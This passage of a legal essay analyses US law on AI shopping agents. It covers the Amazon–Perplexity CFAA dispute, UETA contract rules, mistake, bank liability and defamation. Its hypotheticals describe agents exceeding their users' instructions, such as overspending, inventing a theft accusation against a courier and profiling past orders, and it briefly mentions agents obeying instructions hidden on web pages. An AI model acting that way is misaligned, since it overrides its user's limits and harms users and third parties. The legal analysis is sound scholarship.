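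This test is awkward to apply to software. If the assistant is only a tool, nobody has borrowed anything and the customer is using her own account by unusual means, so the test doesn't help. It is useful if the court instead considers the company that runs the program, as Wu suggests, because a company can agree to act for someone. Perplexity would then have authorisation while its servers were finding her coffee, but would lose that authorisation if it went through five years of her orders to build an advertising profile.

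Providers are unlikely to accept a legal agent's duties, but Kerr's test does not seem to require all of agency law. A court could decide whether the provider was acting on the customer's behalf without deciding what fiduciary duties it owed.

A harder case is an assistant that buys a $1,900 espresso machine when the user asked for coffee. Read strictly, the test would make this a trespass because the purchase was outside the task, which would be an absurd use of a hacking statute. The CFAA probably prevents that result by requiring intentional access, since a provider whose software makes a mistake did not intend to gain access without permission.

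Under Wu's presumption of authorisation, a court would assume that an AI agent acting with its user's permission is authorised, and the website would presumably have to give a reason to think otherwise. But under *Power Ventures*, a letter telling the company running the agent to stop can be enough to end authorisation. The difference matters most when a website just prefers its customers to use its own tools. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity argues that Amazon's real worry is that shoppers will see fewer advertisements. Amazon disputes this and says it acted to protect customers' accounts.

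Platforms have a serious case. Kerr's test depends on what the customer asked for, and a platform that receives only a valid login cannot tell whether the software is doing what she asked, has misunderstood her, or is following a criminal's instructions. Amazon told the Ninth Circuit that the August ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". The National Retail Federation, the News/Media Alliance and Airlines for America also filed briefs in the appeal. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, supports Perplexity and focuses on journalists and researchers, whose work often involves collecting information from websites whose owners would rather they did not.

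Presuming that an AI agent is following its user's instructions seems a better default than giving the website's operator a veto, provided the agent identifies itself. Perplexity's decision not to identify its assistant is hard to defend on this view, because an operator who doesn't know an agent is there can't show that it has strayed from its user's instructions.

### Terms of service

In a footnote, the panel said that its ruling "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms". Amazon alleges that Comet's assistant violated the site's terms of service as well as the computer-crime statutes. Websites have long used terms of service to control logins. In the first *Nosal* appeal, in 2012, Judge Alex Kozinski remarked that Facebook's terms forbade users to let anyone else log in to their accounts, though people commonly let friends and relatives do so.

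Breaking such a promise is much less serious than committing a computer crime. The CFAA carries criminal penalties and applies even to people who never agreed to anything. A contract binds only the people who accepted it, and a website that sues for breach must usually prove the agreement and a loss. If a customer lets an AI agent reorder her coffee, the shop has made a sale and would struggle to show that it lost anything. Even in *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the two, holding that violating a website's terms cannot alone establish liability under the CFAA.

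Amazon can most easily enforce the contract against the customer, because she accepted the terms when she opened her account. Perplexity may never have accepted them. Amazon could argue that Perplexity did so by using the site, or that it knowingly induced customers to break their contracts, which can be a tort. The panel did not address tort, so Amazon could still make the second argument.

Goldman warns that if Perplexity isn't liable because the user does the accessing, the user may instead face a contract claim and conceivably one under the CFAA. A CFAA claim seems unlikely to succeed, since the panel doubted that Congress meant to criminalize shopping this way. But *Van Buren* left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized, and another court might decide differently.

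Goldman also worries that more websites will restrict access by contract, so that people risk legal trouble unless they check the terms of every service they visit. Yet Amazon had made its wishes clear, and Goldman asks why the law should not support them. Website operators need some power to restrict access so they can fend off hostile attacks, though Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

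A shop has little reason to sue its customers. It can instead close a customer's account, which may hurt the customer more than a small award of damages would, or block the software. Constantin reports that by late September Amazon had also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta, from its store.

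## Who is bound, and who pays, when an AI agent exceeds what its user intended?

Suppose the shop has no objection to AI agents. Under US law, the customer who asked for coffee under $40 and got a $1,900 espresso machine is probably bound by the order, unless the shop had reason to know that something had gone wrong. Her bank probably does not have to refund her, and the agent's provider has probably disclaimed responsibility for its mistakes. Often she can send the machine back under the shop's returns policy. The legal rules matter most when she can't return a purchase, as with a non-refundable flight.

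### Is there a contract?

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, or UETA (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. A shopping agent that works unsupervised fits this definition, but one that shows the customer her basket and waits for approval may not, because she has reviewed the purchase herself.

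Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats this almost word for word. The official comment adds that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The customer therefore cannot escape the order merely because no human decided to buy an espresso machine. But section 14 removes only that objection, and ordinary contract law still determines whether the parties have a contract and what its terms are.

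Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was her act. Under the comment, her acts include those of an electronic agent, "i.e., the tool, of the person". The shop can use the valid login as evidence that the order was hers. However, the comment's example is a computer that does what its owner wanted, ordering goods when stock information falls within set parameters. The comment does not discuss a program that departs from its instructions. Section 9 also leaves the effect of an attributed order to the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law.

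The commissioners described electronic agents as tools with "no independent volition", whose users are generally responsible for the results. But they thought that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of the new abilities. This is of limited help to the customer, because a broader definition would place AI agents more securely under section 14, and nothing in the comment suggests that it would release their users.

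The law firm Proskauer finds a better argument for her in the phrase "programing and use". The comment seems to assume that the programmer and the user want the same thing. If a developer built the AI agent to favour a partner's espresso machines and the customer used it to buy coffee, it would be unclear whose intention should count. Proskauer doubts that a small mismatch would shift liability to the developer, though a larger one might.

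The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act leaves the disputed question of attribution to other law. It matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA and whose own electronic signature law doesn't mention electronic agents.

Even a customer who is bound to buy something may dispute the terms. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of a household shopping agent that chooses a suitable replacement product, but from a seller whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. Courts usually enforce standard online terms because the customer had a chance to read them before clicking. That reasoning is weaker when she never saw the checkout page, and Patel expects arguments that the terms are unconscionable, or grossly unfair, to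 become somewhat more successful. The more choices she left to the software, the harder it is to say that she agreed to all the terms of the purchase.

### Can the customer undo the mistake?

Some commentators think that section 10 of UETA can release her from the transaction. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, written for Stanford's CodeX centre, discuss an AI agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that the customer can reverse such a purchase if the AI agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. They add that the statute forbids a provider from removing this right in its terms of service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view.

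The statutory text does not support this reading. Section 10(2) applies to mistakes that a human being makes when "dealing with the electronic agent of another person". It would help someone who typed 100 instead of 1 on a shop's automated order page and got no confirmation screen, provided she promptly notified the shop, returned the goods and had not benefited from them. With the mugs, the customer's own software made the error. The official comment confirms that the rule covers only human error and leaves an electronic agent's own errors mainly to the general law of mistake.

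The customer has to return the goods to "another person", which makes sense only if that person is the seller. Stern and Greenwood could argue that the phrase instead means the company that provides the AI agent, since the agent belongs to that company. But the commissioners also wanted to encourage businesses that use automated ordering to build in safeguards. On the Stanford reading, a shop could lose a sale because software it didn't choose and couldn't change lacked safeguards. If the shop's checkout showed a confirmation page and the AI agent clicked through it, the shop has already done what the commissioners suggested. Stern and Greenwood's practical advice, that providers should let customers review a purchase before it becomes final, is sensible whether or not section 10 requires it.

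That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. Under the rule that Stern and Greenwood quote from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a mistake can release a party from a contract if it concerned a basic assumption, had a material adverse effect on her, and was not a risk she bore. Either the other party must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

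The customer will struggle to meet the last condition. People buy $1,900 espresso machines, and the shop charged its normal price. Her history of buying only coffee is weak evidence of a mistake, since most people who buy an espresso machine haven't bought one recently. An order for 100 identical mugs to a home address is more suspicious. In Stern and Greenwood's example, an AI agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas, and mentions the Texas conference in its note to the hotel. If no person at the hotel or shop looked at the order, a court would also have to decide whose knowledge counts.

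The customer may also have accepted the risk. Stern and Greenwood ask whether AI agents' tendency to ignore instructions is now so well known that anyone who uses one bears the risk. In a dispute between the customer and the shop, a court might well decide that she does, because she, not the shop, chose the software.

### Would agency law change the result?

The rules on authority, applied by analogy, would probably still bind the customer. The purchase may have exceeded the AI agent's actual authority, but the shop never saw the $40 limit, and an undisclosed principal cannot rely on secret limits.

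Now suppose the AI agent identified itself and passed on the $40 limit, but the shop accepted the $1,900 order anyway. The shop could not reasonably have believed the agent had authority to spend that much. If the court treated the software as a tool, the shop would still have had reason to know of the mistake. The customer would have a strong case either way, so the result depends more on what the shop knew than on how the court classifies the software.

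Keeping the goods also has similar effects under both approaches. If the customer sees the charge, unpacks the machine and uses it for a month, she has probably ratified the purchase under agency rules. If the AI is treated as a tool, there is no agent's act to ratify, but someone who keeps using goods after discovering a mistake generally loses the right to undo the contract. Stern and Greenwood suggest that a customer who does not take an opportunity to correct an error has arguably adopted the purchase. That seems too broad if she never read the prompt, because ratification requires knowledge of the material facts.

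### Can she get the money back from her bank?

A customer who is bound to the shop might still hope her bank will treat the payment as unauthorised. Her rights depend on how she paid. Speakers at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed how debit and credit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an AI agent's purchase (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026).

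Debit cards and other electronic payments from a bank account come under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The consumer's liability depends on whether a payment meets this definition. For example, a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose no more than $50 (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*).

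The definition has an exception for a person the consumer gave the card or login to. If a relative borrows a debit card to buy groceries and also buys a television, the card's owner is fully liable, unless she had already told the bank that the relative was no longer allowed to use it. The coffee example is similar, except that an AI agent is not a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the term as a human being or an organisation.

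The customer might therefore argue that the exception does not apply because software is not a "person". But the main definition also requires that a "person" other than the consumer initiated the payment, so on that reading it was not an unauthorised transfer. If the company behind the AI agent counts as the person who initiated the payment, the first part of the definition is met, but the exception applies because the customer gave that company access to her card. Regulation E does not plainly cover software, and the customer seems to lose on either reading.

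A consumer has a better case that a payment was unauthorised if a criminal was involved. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a payment as unauthorised if a thief makes it using account details stolen by hacking a company the consumer had shared them with. The answer is less clear when a criminal plants hidden instructions on a web page and the AI agent follows them, because the criminal never obtains her details. But he still causes a payment she did not authorise, so the purpose of the rule favours her.

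Regulation Z also limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. A bank could argue that a customer who saved her card for an AI agent to use had given the agent at least apparent authority.

Some banks have set their own rules before courts have settled these questions. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts, though some services can still get read-only access. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo updated its online agreement in November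 and told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money.

Such a clause may achieve very little. The CFPB's FAQs state that no agreement can take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If the law already treats an AI agent's mistaken payment as authorised, the bank does not need the clause. If the payment is unauthorised, the clause cannot make the customer pay more than the law allows. The clause could still discourage customers from complaining. Regulators are reportedly looking at whether banks' liability policies on AI agents are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect growing use of AI agents to lead to litigation.

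### Can she recover from the provider?

The customer's remaining option is to try to recover the loss from the company that supplied the AI agent. At the November conference, an enforcement lawyer from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There is a good case for this, since the provider can test the software and add a spending limit that works. But the terms of service will usually leave the loss with the user. Proskauer found that the terms of early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to indemnify the companies, which means covering the cost of certain claims against them.

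A court may refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or unconscionable. If the provider advertised that its AI agent would never exceed a budget, the customer or a state attorney general could also allege a deceptive practice. A negligence claim would be harder to win, because US tort law often does not compensate people for purely financial losses from a product that failed to work properly.

Agency law would give her a more direct claim, but against the company. If a court accepted Wu's suggestion that the company, not its program, is the legal agent, the company would have exceeded its instructions and could be liable to her for the resulting loss. This may be the most useful remedy agency law could give her, because it would not require an innocent shop to cancel the sale.

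### Harm to other people

Suppose the espresso machine arrives broken, and the customer tells her AI agent to complain. The agent posts a review that falsely accuses the courier, by name, of theft. The courier has no contract with anyone involved, so his claim is in tort.

Section 7.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* can make a principal liable for conduct she authorised or ratified if it would have been a tort had she done it herself, even if the agent committed no tort. The rule can therefore apply to software, which cannot commit a tort. But the customer asked for a complaint, not a false accusation, so actual authority is doubtful. She might ratify the review if she learned that it was false and chose to leave it up.

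The courier could also rely on section 7.05, on negligent selection and supervision. His case would be fairly strong if the AI agent had invented facts before and she still let it post without checking its posts. If this was its first mistake of this kind and the provider had given no warning, she may not have been negligent. Treating the software as a tool would not necessarily make his case easier, because defamation generally requires at least negligence by the person who published the statement.

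The choice of theory matters more for businesses. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if it hired and supervised him carefully. If it replaces him with software that the law treats as a tool, a victim may have to show that the employer itself was careless. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. They also argue that the law should judge AI agents by objective standards of conduct, since the software has no intentions.

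This argument is persuasive for a company that used to employ people to answer complaints. Otherwise the company could save their wages and reduce its legal exposure while the public faced the same risk. The argument is less relevant to the espresso customer, who was never going to hire anyone to write her reviews. The natural comparison for her is the care she would have taken if she had written the review herself.

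*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision, is consistent with Ayres and Balkin's view. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. But the airline had put the chatbot on its own website and could have tested it or corrected its answers. Consumers can do little of this with an AI agent that a company designed, so the case does not show that they should be liable for its errors in the same way. The decision also does not bind other courts.

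The courier could instead sue the developer or provider for negligence or a defective design. He never accepted the terms of service, so their disclaimers don't bind him. But if the provider paid him damages, it might use an indemnity clause to demand the money from the customer. That would undo much of the benefit of an approach like Kolt's, which places liability on whoever could best have prevented the harm. Courts also disagree about whether software is a "product" under strict product liability, which doesn't require a victim to prove negligence.

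### What a signed permission could prove

Many of these disputes depend on what the customer allowed and whether anyone else knew it. When an AI agent has a shopper's full credentials, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, PYMNTS reported from the November conference. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes to remedy this with a system that extends the technical standards that already let people sign in to one website using an account from another.

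It uses three digital credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the AI agent, and the third, the delegation token, links the two and records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The token can expire or be revoked, and its digital signature lets a website check that nobody has altered it. For the coffee order, the token might allow the agent to spend up to $40 on coffee at this shop until Friday. The shop's computer could then automatically reject an order for the espresso machine.

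If the shop received the token and accepted the order anyway, the customer would have good evidence that it knew of the limit. That would undermine any claim of apparent authority and support her defence of mistake. She might also be able to use section 10(1) of UETA, which applies when two parties agree on a security procedure to detect errors. If only one of them follows it, and the other would have caught the error by doing so, the party who followed it can avoid the effect of the mistaken order. The customer would need to show that the shop had agreed to check the token. The same record could help the shop if she had approved a limit of $2,000 and later regretted the purchase.

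A signature does not show what an ambiguous instruction meant. "My usual coffee" could refer to the brand the customer has bought most often or the one she bought last month, and a $38 bag of the wrong beans would still meet the token's terms. South and colleagues discuss translating ordinary-language instructions into precise rules that a computer can enforce, but software can make mistakes in the translation too. If it misread $40 as $4,000 and the customer approved the result without looking closely, the signed token would be evidence against her.
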